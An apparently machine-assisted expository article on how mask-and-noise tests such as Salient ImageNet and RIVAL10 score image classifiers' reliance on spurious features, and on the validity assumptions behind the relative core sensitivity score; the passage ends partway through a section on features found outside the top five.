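# Validity of mask and noise tests for spurious feature reliance in image classifiers

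## How mask and noise tests score reliance on spurious features

Mask and noise tests estimate how much an image classifier relies on parts of a picture that do not belong to the object it should recognise. A tester marks a region of the image with a mask, adds random noise inside or outside that region, and measures how much the classifier's accuracy drops. In photos of ducks on water, if noise on the water lowers accuracy more than noise on the duck, the tester takes this as a sign that the classifier relies on the water. Researchers at the University of Maryland built the main versions of the test in 2021 and 2022 and used them to rank dozens of models. Some rankings were surprising, and how far to trust them depends on details of the masks, the noise and the scoring formula.

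### Classifiers, core features and spurious features

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, about 1,300 training images per class, and a separate set of 50,000 test images. Each image has a single label, which does not indicate which pixels it is based on. Standard training reinforces the use of anything in the picture that helps predict the label.

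A classifier can give the right answer by relying on spurious features. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, give the example of a network trained to tell camels from cows that associated cows with green pasture and failed on cows on a beach. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the scan. It did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals.

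A core feature is a visual feature that is always part of the object named by the class label. A spurious feature often occurs with the object but is not part of it. For the ImageNet class "drake", a male duck, the bird's head is core and the water is spurious. Singla and Feizi first used a different definition, telling their annotators that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the label. The annotators then marked the limbs of dogs as spurious, since a dog can still be recognised as a dog when its limbs are out of view.

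Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. Mountains, for example, are spurious for the alpine ibex but core for the volcano. Spurious features can help a model as well as mislead it. Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the model classifies it correctly because of the flame, a spurious feature. In another photograph, the same model mistakes a fireboat for an airship because of what looks like a cloudy sky.

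The tests are meant to measure reliance, the extent to which a prediction depends on the content of a feature. A model may also lose accuracy because it is sensitive to any disturbance in that part of the image. This sensitivity is a different property, and it is hard to separate from reliance in a noise test.

### Adversarial training and neural features

To find core and spurious features without asking people to outline them in a million photographs, the Maryland group used a special kind of network as a detector. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: images that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gets them wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the standard defence as a problem with two opposed parts:

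$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within an allowed set $S$, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under that change. In practice, an algorithm alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back into $S$ if it falls outside, and repeats this several times. The network then trains on the resulting image.

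This is called adversarial training, and a robust model is one trained this way. In the work discussed here, $S$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$, meaning the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes cannot exceed $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the model more robust but usually somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images.

A neural network processes an image in layers. The layer just before the class scores outputs a list of numbers, called neural features. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these features, so whatever the network has extracted from the image can affect the score only through them.

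Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared the neural features of standard and robust networks. In a standard network, an almost invisible change to an image could make its features nearly match those of a completely different image. In a robust network, the features matched only once the image resembled the target. They also altered images to maximise a single feature. Standard networks mostly produced meaningless patterns, while robust ones produced things a person could recognise, and the same feature produced the same kind of thing from different starting images. This suggested that if a unit in a robust network responds to something nameable, people need to name it only once and can then use the unit to find it in all other images.

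### Salient ImageNet, step by step

Singla and Feizi took the shortcut. Their detector was a robust ResNet-50, a 50-layer member of a common family of convolutional networks (networks that build up their view of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels), trained with $\epsilon = 3$. It has 2,048 neural features, too many for anyone to inspect for every class, so they kept only the features that contribute most to each class score. For class $i$ they collected the training images on which the robust model predicts $i$ and averaged each neural feature over those images. They then multiplied the average by the weight that connects the feature to the class:

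$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

$IV_{i,j}$ is the importance of feature $j$ for class $i$, $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight. Singla and Feizi selected the five features with the highest importance. Earlier methods had picked features that correlate with the model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi dropped that criterion because a model may use a spurious feature to classify every image correctly, which leaves no mistakes to trace.

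Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each pair of a class and a feature. They saw the five images that activate the feature most, heatmaps of where it is active, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it, along with a definition of the class and three sample photographs. They decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object, or background. The feature counted as core if a majority chose "main object" and as spurious otherwise. The first round covered 1,160 pairs, with five features for each of 232 classes, chosen largely from those with the highest and lowest accuracy. The workers judged 1,000 pairs core and 160 spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

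The masks come from the same network. In a ResNet, each neural feature is the average of a coarse grid of activations, with one cell for each area of the image. The grid shows where the feature responds. Singla and Feizi rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged it to the size of the image. The result, called a neural activation map, serves as a soft mask, with values ranging from near 0 where the feature is inactive to near 1 where it is most active.

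They kept the maps for the 65 training images per pair, about 5% of a class, on which the feature was most active. Judgements about five images were therefore applied to all 65. To check this for the 160 spurious features, a second group of workers compared heatmaps from the top and bottom of the 65. For 152 features (95%), a majority found that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The finished dataset contained 52,521 images.

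To test a model, one adds noise through the mask:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $m$ is the mask and $z$ is random noise, drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The image receives the full noise where the mask is 1 and doesn't change where it is 0. Singla and Feizi decided against painting the region black because the models had never trained on images with black patches, so a fall in accuracy might come from the unfamiliar patch rather than the loss of the feature. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the noise left the image's content visible, which they also expected to limit the harm from badly fitting masks.

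For example, a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Noise on either of the two spurious features reduced its accuracy by more than 41 percentage points, while noise on any of the three core features reduced it by at most 4.6 points. The core maps cover less area and so add less noise overall, but when Singla and Feizi raised $\sigma$ on the core features until the total noise was comparable, accuracy still fell by no more than 17 points. The drake result is striking, but other classes also showed large gaps. Of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, 34 had one whose corruption reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than corrupting at least one core feature did.

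### The 2022 expansion and its two accuracies

Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all of ImageNet the following year. Their Salient ImageNet-1M covers 5,000 pairs of class and feature, of which workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. At least one feature is spurious in 357 classes, and all five are spurious in 15 of them. In the heatmap check, now over 260 images per pair, core features were more consistent (96.5%) than spurious ones (86.8%). The check tested whether one robust network's features stay consistent from image to image, not whether other networks use the same features.

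The test set consists of the 65 most active images for every pair, 226,946 in total after removing duplicates. The remaining 1,054,221 images form a training set. The two sets total 1,281,167 images, the size of ImageNet's own training set, and the dataset's website, Salient Imagenet, lists 6,405,835 masks, five for each image. The test images were not held out from most of the models examined, which had already seen them during training. This helps explain why a standard ResNet-50 classifies 92.2% of them correctly before noise is added.

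In the original dataset, the two accuracies came from different sets of images, because one required a spurious mask and the other a core mask. The spurious maps also often spilled over onto the object. After expanding the dataset, Singla and colleagues used only images with at least one core mask. They merged each image's core maps by taking the highest value at each pixel, then widened the result because the maps often missed part of the object. This widening, called dilation, replaces each pixel of the mask with the largest value in the 5-by-5 square around it. Fifteen rounds of dilation push the edge of the mask outward by 30 pixels.

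Everything outside the widened core mask $\tilde c$ counts as non-core, so the 630 spurious labels play no direct part in the scores. Noise outside the core covers water, sky, grass and blank wall, whether or not a worker labelled them spurious.

Two numbers come out of the test, and their names are easy to read backwards.

| Measure | Where the noise goes | What stays clean | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
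| Core accuracy | Outside the core mask, $x + \sigma(z \odot (1-\tilde c))$ | The object | High |
| Spurious accuracy | On the core mask, $x + \sigma(z \odot \tilde c)$ | The surroundings | Low |

Core accuracy is thus accuracy with noise *outside* the core, and it measures how well the model classifies a clean object in noisy surroundings. Both figures are averages over the images of each class and then over classes, with noise at $\sigma = 0.25$. Singla and colleagues explicitly assume that noise in a region should have no effect if the model does not use the region's content, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model does use it.

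### Relative core sensitivity

Relative core sensitivity (RCS) divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap the model could have had. A model that relies on the object should be accurate when the object is clean and inaccurate when it is noisy, so its gap should be large. But a model that is robust to noise of any kind will be accurate in both cases, and its gap will be small whichever features it relies on. The division is meant to correct for this.

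Singla and colleagues treat the mean of core accuracy $a_C$ and spurious accuracy $a_S$, $\bar a = (a_C + a_S)/2$, as a stand-in for general noise robustness, meaning how well the model keeps its accuracy under noise anywhere in the image. For a fixed $\bar a$, each point added to $a_C$ must come off $a_S$. Since both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, this limits the gap between them.

- If $\bar a$ is at least one half, $a_C$ reaches 1 first. Then $a_S = 2\bar a - 1$, and the gap is $2(1-\bar a)$.
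- If $\bar a$ is at most one half, $a_S$ reaches 0 first. Then $a_C = 2\bar a$, and the gap is $2\bar a$.

In both cases the limit is twice the smaller of $\bar a$ and $1-\bar a$, which gives

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that noise lowers accuracy equally inside and outside the core, and a negative value means that it lowers accuracy more outside the core. On a graph with spurious accuracy on the horizontal axis and core accuracy on the vertical axis, RCS is the model's distance from the diagonal divided by the distance from the diagonal to the edge of the square along the same line.

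For the standard ResNet-50, core accuracy is 84.47% and spurious accuracy 57.59%. The gap is 0.2688 and the mean 0.7103, so

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{0.2688}{2 \times (1 - 0.7103)} = \frac{0.2688}{0.5794} \approx 0.46$$

DeiT-B/16, a transformer, has accuracies of 94.62% and 91.61%. The gap is only 0.0301, about a ninth of the ResNet's. But its mean accuracy is so high that the largest possible gap is just 0.1377. Dividing the gap by this maximum gives a score of 0.22, about half the ResNet's. The choice of divisor therefore strongly affects the score, and other ways of correcting for noise robustness are possible.

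### RIVAL10, with masks drawn by people

The formula came from a related project by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues. Their 2022 computer vision conference paper, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced it as relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) for the RIVAL10 dataset. RFS uses the same arithmetic, but accuracy with noise on the background replaces core accuracy, and accuracy with noise on the object replaces spurious accuracy.

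RIVAL10 differs in that people, not a neural network, made its masks. The dataset has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in 10 broad classes, such as bird, cat, ship and truck, and each class combines two ImageNet classes. Paid workers outlined the whole object in every picture, along with attributes such as beaks, wheels and floppy ears. These outlines are also imperfect. On control images with known answers, the overlap between the worker's mask and the reference mask averaged 74.5% of the total area the two covered.

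Moayeri and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise, using seven evenly spaced levels from 30/255 to 210/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They repeated the noise ten times for each image, region and strength, which comes to about 350,000 trials per model on a test set of about 5,000 images.

A network with 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot directly classify images into RIVAL10's ten classes, so the researchers froze each network and trained a new final layer on RIVAL10. All the models then exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. Singla and colleagues object that the new layer weights the neural features differently from the old one. It may also ignore features that matter only for finer distinctions, since telling a bird from a truck requires less detail than telling a goldfinch from a house finch. Their own test leaves the models unchanged, but it depends on masks from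 a robust network, which RIVAL10 does not need.

### The findings of 2022

Singla and colleagues tested 42 models on Salient ImageNet-1M. All of the models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results describe classifiers from that period. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still divides features into core and non-core, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses masks of backgrounds and accompanying objects to study what classifiers depend on.

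Five of the 42 models give an idea of the range:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50, $\epsilon = 1$ | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| Robust ResNet-50, $\epsilon = 3$ | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

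Singla and colleagues' first main conclusion was that vision transformers rely more on spurious features than convolutional networks do. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them, however far apart they are. Transformers averaged an RCS of 0.23, compared with 0.41 for convolutional networks. Singla and colleagues conjectured that transformers lack some helpful built-in assumption about images, or that the heavy alteration of training images common in transformer training damages the core regions.

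On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers sometimes scored below ResNets at low noise, but transformers' scores rose as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets' scores stayed mostly flat. The larger benchmark uses a single noise level, 0.25, which is close to the second weakest of the seven used on RIVAL10, so it tests transformers in the range where they score lowest.

The two transformer versions of CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to their captions, had the lowest scores, 0.14 and 0.12. They were tested "zero-shot", meaning that they classified ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet labels, by checking which class description fit each image best. Singla and colleagues suspected that the text side of the model gives it another way to pick up spurious associations. CLIP also differs from most of the other models in its training data, and *Corner Cases*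 (2025) cites an earlier finding that training data affects reliance on spurious features more than training method does.

The researchers were most surprised that adversarial training lowered the average ResNet score from 0.44 to 0.38, because robust models were expected to be more dependable and a robust model had supplied the masks. At $\epsilon = 3$, the scores of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell to about 0.31, but at $\epsilon = 1$ both networks scored slightly *higher* than their standard counterparts. In RIVAL10, robust ResNets had the lowest scores of any group and the size of $\epsilon$ made little difference, so the two tests agree about the strongly robust networks but disagree about the mildly robust ones.

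## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

All of these rankings depend on the inference that if noise in one part of a picture lowers a model's accuracy, the model relies on what that part shows. Measurement theory, which grew out of psychological and educational testing, treats such inferences under the name of construct validity. A construct is the attribute a tester wants to measure, in this case reliance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, defines a test as having construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure.

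Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score supports a substantial conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. They recommend writing down the intended conclusion and the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A single failed assumption can invalidate the conclusion. In their ImageNet case study, they trust the ranking of the models, which stays much the same on other image datasets, but not the absolute error rates. Because this finding is about accuracy, rankings of models by their reliance on spurious features need a separate check.

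### The argument in six premises

The case for reading RCS as a measure of reliance goes roughly as follows:

1. If a model does not use the content of a region, noise in that region has no effect on its accuracy.
2. So if noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model uses the region's content.
3. If noise in a region does not lower accuracy, the model does not use the region's content.
4. A larger drop means greater use.
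5. The mask separates the object from everything that is not part of it.
6. Dividing by the largest possible gap makes models with different noise robustness comparable.

If all six hold, a model with a higher RCS relies more on the object, relative to its surroundings, than a model with a lower one.

Singla and colleagues explicitly state premises 1 and 2, which are logically equivalent. Premise 3 is the converse and doesn't follow from them, but the tests need it whenever high core accuracy counts as a sign that a model ignores the surroundings. Premise 4 turns a yes-or-no claim into a matter of degree, which any ranking requires. Premises 5 and 6 depend on how well the heatmaps fit and how the formula behaves, but the first four would have to hold even if the masks and formula were perfect.

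### What noise does besides removing content

Premise 1 is not safe, because noise adds something to the picture as well as removing information, and the network has to process what was added. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) draws this distinction for experiments that overwrite the value of one component inside a network. Overwriting can delete information that the network needed, but it can also insert information that makes the network treat the input as a different input or creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson count only the deletion as evidence that the component matters.

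They also measured how much the distinction matters in the small language model GPT-2-small. For each component, they found the constant value that did the least damage and compared it with the common choice of zero. Both replacements delete everything the component carried about the input. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did, so the rest of the damage from zero came from inserted information. The percentage doesn't carry over to patches of a photograph, though the mechanism might.

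In a mask and noise test, then, a drop after noise on a duck's pond can have four causes:

- The network loses useful content. It can no longer detect water, and water was part of its evidence for "drake".
- The network gains false evidence. The grain resembles the texture of some other class, such as "window screen". (Blacking out a region instead can cause missingness bias, a distortion that comes from the way the region is removed.)
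- The noise disturbs how the network processes the rest of the picture. A grid cell over the duck's neck also takes in pixels from the water beside it, so noise on the water can change the network's response to the neck.
- The model is fragile in general and loses the same accuracy wherever the noise falls.

When masking the water in an image lowers a classifier's accuracy, only the part of the drop caused by losing useful content shows reliance on the water. The mask can also lower accuracy by disturbing the rest of the network's processing. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label sequences, gives an idea of how large such a disturbance can be. Removing a component from those networks also cut a path that other parts shared. Estimates of the component's importance differed by roughly a factor of ten, depending on whether the researchers removed it from a trained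 network or retrained the network without it.

Premise 1 would be true by definition if any response to a region's pixels counted as use of its content. A drop in accuracy would then always show use, but it would not show that the water mattered. A model that recognizes ducks just as well on gravel could count as relying on ponds.

The choice of noise makes a drop in accuracy even harder to interpret. Singla and Feizi expected predictions to stay the same because noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves the content visible. If the water is still recognisable, it is odd to treat a drop as evidence that the network can no longer detect it. Perhaps the network depends on fine texture that people overlook and the noise destroys, so the content really is gone for the network. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish this explanation from the other three.

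### A classifier that ignores the water and fails the test

A hypothetical classifier shows how badly premise 2 can fail. It gives "ship" 6 points if it detects a hull, and nothing else affects that score. It gives "window screen" 1 point for every 10% of the picture that looks grainy. It predicts the class with more points.

The tester has 100 photographs of ships. The hull fills half the picture in 50 of them and a fifth of the picture in the other 50. The noise is mild enough that the classifier can still detect the hull.

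In the first 50 photographs, noise on the surroundings covers half the picture, so "window screen" gets 5 points and "ship" wins with 6. In the other 50, the noise covers 80%, so "window screen" gets 8 points and the classifier is wrong. Core accuracy is therefore 50%. Noise on the hull never gives "window screen" more than 5 points, so spurious accuracy is 100%. The gap is −0.5 and the largest possible gap is 0.5, so RCS is −1, the worst possible score.

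This classifier would still label all 100 ships correctly if one moved them to a desert or a car park. Premise 2 would therefore lead a tester to conclude wrongly that it relies on the sea. Swapping one ordinary background for another would have shown the mistake, because a swap changes the content without adding grain.

Measurement theorists call this problem construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that scores depend on something other than what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Samuel Messick named it as one of two main threats to validity. The other is construct under-representation, in which a test leaves out part of what it should measure.

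Recent work has not resolved the ambiguity. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measure reliance on shape, texture and colour by suppressing each in turn. When they cut pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the patches, which breaks up local shape, a standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its original accuracy and one with a modern training recipe kept 62%. They conclude that modern training reduces reliance on local shape, but the newer network may simply handle scrambled pictures better. They did run a useful check by measuring what several of their alterations removed and preserved. For instance, their texture-suppressing filter cut their texture measure to 52% of its original value and left their shape measure at 80%. These measurements are evidence about which content an alteration removes, but they don't show what misleading cues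 it adds.

### When comparing two regions helps

The tests compare the drop in accuracy from noise on the object with the drop from noise on the surroundings, in the same images and the same model. Defenders of the tests reasonably argue that this comparison answers the charge of fragility, because any damage that noise does regardless of where it is placed should cancel.

The results of Singla and colleagues show why a single drop in accuracy is not enough. Noise on the surroundings lowers the accuracy of the small transformer ViT-T/16 by 24.3 percentage points and that of DeiT-B/16 by 1.1. Under Premise 4, those drops would mean that ViT-T/16 relies on backgrounds far more than DeiT-B/16 does. But noise on the object lowers ViT-T/16's accuracy by 49.3 points, and its RCS of 0.52 is the fourth highest of the 42 models, well above DeiT-B/16's 0.22.

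How much the comparison cancels is easiest to see in symbols. Suppose the drop from noise in a region is the sum of four parts: lost content $u$, false evidence $f$, disturbance of the rest $d$, and general fragility $g$. With subscript $o$ for noise on the object and $s$ for noise on the surroundings,

$$a_C - a_S = (u_o - u_s) + (f_o - f_s) + (d_o - d_s)$$

Comparing the two regions removes general fragility $g$, which is by definition the same for both. It removes false evidence and disturbance only if they are also equal for both regions. In the imagined classifier, they are equal when the hull fills half the picture. Noise on either region then gives "window screen" 5 points, and the prediction is the same. They are unequal when the hull fills a fifth of the picture, because noise on the surroundings then covers four times the area that noise on the hull does.

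Unequal area is the easiest of these problems to address. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their analysis with the total amount of noise held equal across regions and obtained similar results. For the drake class, Singla and Feizi applied stronger noise to the core features, which roughly equalized the total, and noise on the spurious features still reduced accuracy far more. Neither area nor general fragility can explain a difference that large. Either the network used the surroundings, or noise there was unusually misleading for this class.

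The sum also assumes that the four parts are additive, which fails when accuracy is already too low to fall much further. ViT-T/16, for example, has only 11.7% accuracy with noise on the object.

Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one model, because the effects of a disturbance may spread further in some models than in others. Moayeri and colleagues suggest, from an experiment with greyed-out backgrounds, that a change in one region affects the processing of unchanged regions much less in transformers than in ResNets. If so, $d_o - d_s$ can differ between the two families, which may explain some of the difference in their scores.

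### A classifier that uses the water and passes

Comparing regions is no help when a model has more evidence than it needs. A second imagined classifier answers "ship" if it detects a hull or water. Either is enough, and it treats the two exactly alike. This time the noise is strong enough to hide whatever it covers. Three sets of 100 ship photographs give three different results:

| Photographs | Core accuracy (noise on surroundings) | Spurious accuracy (noise on hull) | RCS |
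|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with hull and water visible | 100% | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
| 90 with both, 10 in dry dock with no water | 100% | 90% | 1 |
| 90 with both, 10 with the hull lost in fog | 90% | 100% | −1 |

In the first set, neither kind of noise lowers accuracy, so by premise 3 the classifier uses neither the hull nor the water. Yet hiding both would reduce accuracy to zero. In the other sets, ten unusual photographs are enough to move the score from one end of the scale to the other, though the classifier hasn't changed. Even where its score is perfect, the classifier would still label an empty sea a ship. The test misses this error because every picture in it contains the object. Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, covers that case.

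Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments which remove one cause at a time will systematically miss such causes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly concludes that finding no effect from removing a component inside a network is not by itself evidence that the component is unimportant.

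Real classifiers can often recognize the same image from different parts of it. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a search through 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 49 patches, for minimal sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of a network's confidence. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such set, even when the sets could share no more than one patch. Both sets may lie on the object, so this figure does not measure how often a background can substitute for the object.

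The published accuracies give a more direct bound. A standard ResNet-50's core and spurious accuracies are measured on the same images and add up to 142%, so it must classify at least 42% of those images correctly under each kind of noise (weighting classes equally). For DeiT-B/16 the figure is at least 86%. In those images, either each region was sufficient on its own or the noise was too weak to hide anything. Either way, they don't show which region the model relies on more, and DeiT's score depends on at most the remaining 14%.

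### Necessary, sufficient and contributing features

"The model uses the water" can mean several things. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives exact definitions for sets of pixels. A minimal set is sufficient if the classifier returns its original answer when shown only those pixels, and necessary if hiding only those pixels changes the answer. In a picture with both a hull and water, each is sufficient for the hull-or-water classifier and neither is necessary.

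If we treat noise as hiding part of the image, core accuracy is roughly the share of images in which the object alone is enough for a correct prediction, and spurious accuracy is roughly the share in which the surroundings alone are enough. RCS compares these two shares, so it can miss a feature that contributes to a prediction but isn't enough on its own.

Suppose a classifier labels an image "ship" if it scores at least 5 points, with a clear hull adding 6 and water adding 3. Noise on the water lowers a clear ship's score from 9 to 6, so the label stays correct. The same noise lowers the score of a distant ship, whose hull adds only 3 points, from 6 to 3, so the classifier gets it wrong. The water adds 3 points in both images, but losing them reduces accuracy only on the distant ship.

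The probability a model gives to the correct class can change even when its accuracy does not. Moayeri and colleagues also computed RFS for each image, using this probability instead of accuracy. Ships stood out because models of similar size were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the ship. A separate look at heatmaps pointed to water and coasts, which makes reliance on the setting more plausible than the noise result alone would.

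Regions often seem to contribute to a classification without being necessary for it. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments, about 4% of the pixels were sufficient for the original answer on average, while a set that was both sufficient and necessary, and also restored the original confidence, took about 53%. Pixels can also count against the original answer. From a photograph of a ladybug, they extracted a few pixels that a ResNet-50 still classified as "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to a newt, although the network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. Their method blanks out the hidden pixels, so the network is responding to unusual images. Even so, what a region contributes clearly depends on what else is visible, so a single drop in accuracy cannot measure it.

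### Reliance and harm

A model can rely on a spurious feature and be better off for it. The matchstick whose flame gave it away is such a case, and the fireboat that a cloudy sky turned into an airship is the opposite. Singla and colleagues estimated how often each happens, without using any noise. They took 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious feature, and looked at the images that their robust ResNet-50 assigned to each class. For core and spurious features separately, they compared average activation on the wrongly assigned images, $v_{\text{wrong}}$, with that on the correctly assigned ones, $v_{\text{right}}$:

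$$\frac{v_{\text{wrong}} - v_{\text{right}}}{\max(v_{\text{wrong}},\, v_{\text{right}})}$$

In 84 classes, images wrongly assigned to the class activated the spurious features more and the core features less than correctly assigned images did, so the spurious features appear to have caused the mistakes. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped to tell true members of the class from false ones. The results for the other 223 classes were unclear.

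Cases of harm outnumber cases of benefit by about five to one, but the comparison is biased toward that result. An image without the object can be assigned to the class only if something other than a strong core signal raises its score, so high spurious activations among the misclassified images are partly to be expected. The count also covers only one model, the same one used to produce the masks.

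If adding noise to the water in an image makes a model fail, and the cause is the lost content, then the water was helping the model classify that image correctly. Relying on the setting does harm in other images, such as cows on a beach or X-rays from a new hospital, where the usual setting is missing or replaced by one typical of another class. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy and hurt some groups more than others, and they say the view that such features are always harmful is incomplete.

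Adding noise can also raise accuracy by hiding features that were misleading the model, and RCS then counts the gain in the model's favour. When Singla and colleagues added noise to the surroundings of the object, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. One natural explanation is that some backgrounds had been misleading the model, which would mean that it was using them. But the gain raises core accuracy, and so raises the model's score for relying on the object. It accounts for 45% of the gap between the model's accuracy with noise on the surroundings and its accuracy with noise on the object.

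## Whether features labelled in one robust model apply to other models

Premise 5 is that the mask separates the object from everything else. In Salient ImageNet, this separation depends on labels that crowd workers gave to the neural features of a single robust ResNet-50. Testers then apply those labels to dozens of other classifiers, most of which were not adversarially trained.

Suppose a tester adds noise wherever one of the robust network's features is active, sees a vision transformer fail on ducks, and concludes that the transformer relies on water. The conclusion needs three claims:

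- The neural feature responds to one visual attribute, water, in all the images where the tester uses its map.
- Water is spurious for the class, as the workers decided.
- The transformer uses water as well.

A feature can meet the first two conditions perfectly and still be peculiar to the network it came from.

RCS requires somewhat less than this, because it merges all the core maps of an image and ignores which attribute each one represents. It can fairly test a transformer that recognises ducks by their feet even if the robust network has no feature for feet, as long as the widened core mask covers them. The score is wrong when the model relies on part of the object that falls outside the mask, or on background inside the mask that workers labelled core.

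### What the crowd workers confirmed

Singla and colleagues checked the 260 images per pair of class and feature by showing workers 15 heatmaps in three panels, running from strong activations to the weakest, and asking whether all three panels focused on the same thing. Of the 4,370 core pairs, 4,216 passed (96.48%), and of the 630 spurious pairs, 547 passed (86.83%). The paper gives the pass mark as a majority of the five workers in one place and as four out of five in another, so it is unclear how strict the check was.

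These rates are good evidence for the first claim, at least within a class, but they are not evidence for the third, because every heatmap came from one network. The rule for building the test set also covers all 5,000 pairs, including those that failed the check, so the maps of 154 core features that failed can still contribute to core masks.

A feature may not mean the same thing in different classes, and the workers judged each class separately. The robust network has 2,048 neural features for 5,000 pairs, so the features that appear at all must appear for at least two classes on average. This often looks harmless. Feature 925 is spurious for the drake, the black swan, the American coot, the red-breasted merganser and the hippopotamus, which all spend time in water. Feature 961 is spurious for the catamaran, the missile and the sandbar, perhaps because of open sky or sea. But Neuhaus,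 Augustin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that some features are labelled core for one class and spurious for another although the images look quite different.

### Wrong labels

Workers can also misjudge a feature that is perfectly consistent. Singla and Feizi give the example of a heatmap that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Only the image altered to exaggerate the feature shows that the feature responds to the wires. The workers had these altered images but seem to have made little use of them. In their written reasons, they mentioned the "highlighted" attributes more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones 29 times.

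Close votes can give similar features different labels, as happened with the class "groom". Neuhaus and colleagues found that four of its five features respond most strongly to very similar images, with similar heatmaps. The workers labelled three of the four spurious and one core, and three of the four decisions were 3 to 2. When a tester adds noise to the "core" of a groom picture, some of it therefore lands on areas that the workers mostly judged to be context. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid such splits by requiring two labellers to agree. It is unknown how many other classes have this problem.

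### Cues outside the top five

The workers saw only five features per class, and Singla and Feizi's selection method disfavors cues that appear in a minority of images. They ranked features by importance, which is a feature's average activation multiplied by its weight. A feature that adds 4 points to the class score in 15% of images and nothing in the rest has an average contribution of 0.6, so it ranks below a feature that adds 1 point in every image, even though the first feature may decide the prediction in the images where it appears.

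Singla and Feizi suspected that five features were too few. They found at least 19 spurious features at each of the five ranks, and more at ranks four and five than at the first three, so the counts don't suggest that spurious features run out after the fifth.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neural features instead. For each class, they multiplied every feature by its weight for that class, then applied principal component analysis to the results for the class's training images. This method finds the combinations that vary most across the data. The combinations are at right angles to one another, so each tends to pick out a different group of images, whereas several single features chosen by their averages often pick out the same group.

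For three classes in which the earlier labels contained no spurious feature, this method found one:

| Class | Spurious feature found by Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Koala | Eucalyptus and other plants |
| Indigo bunting | Twigs |
| Mountain bike | Forest |

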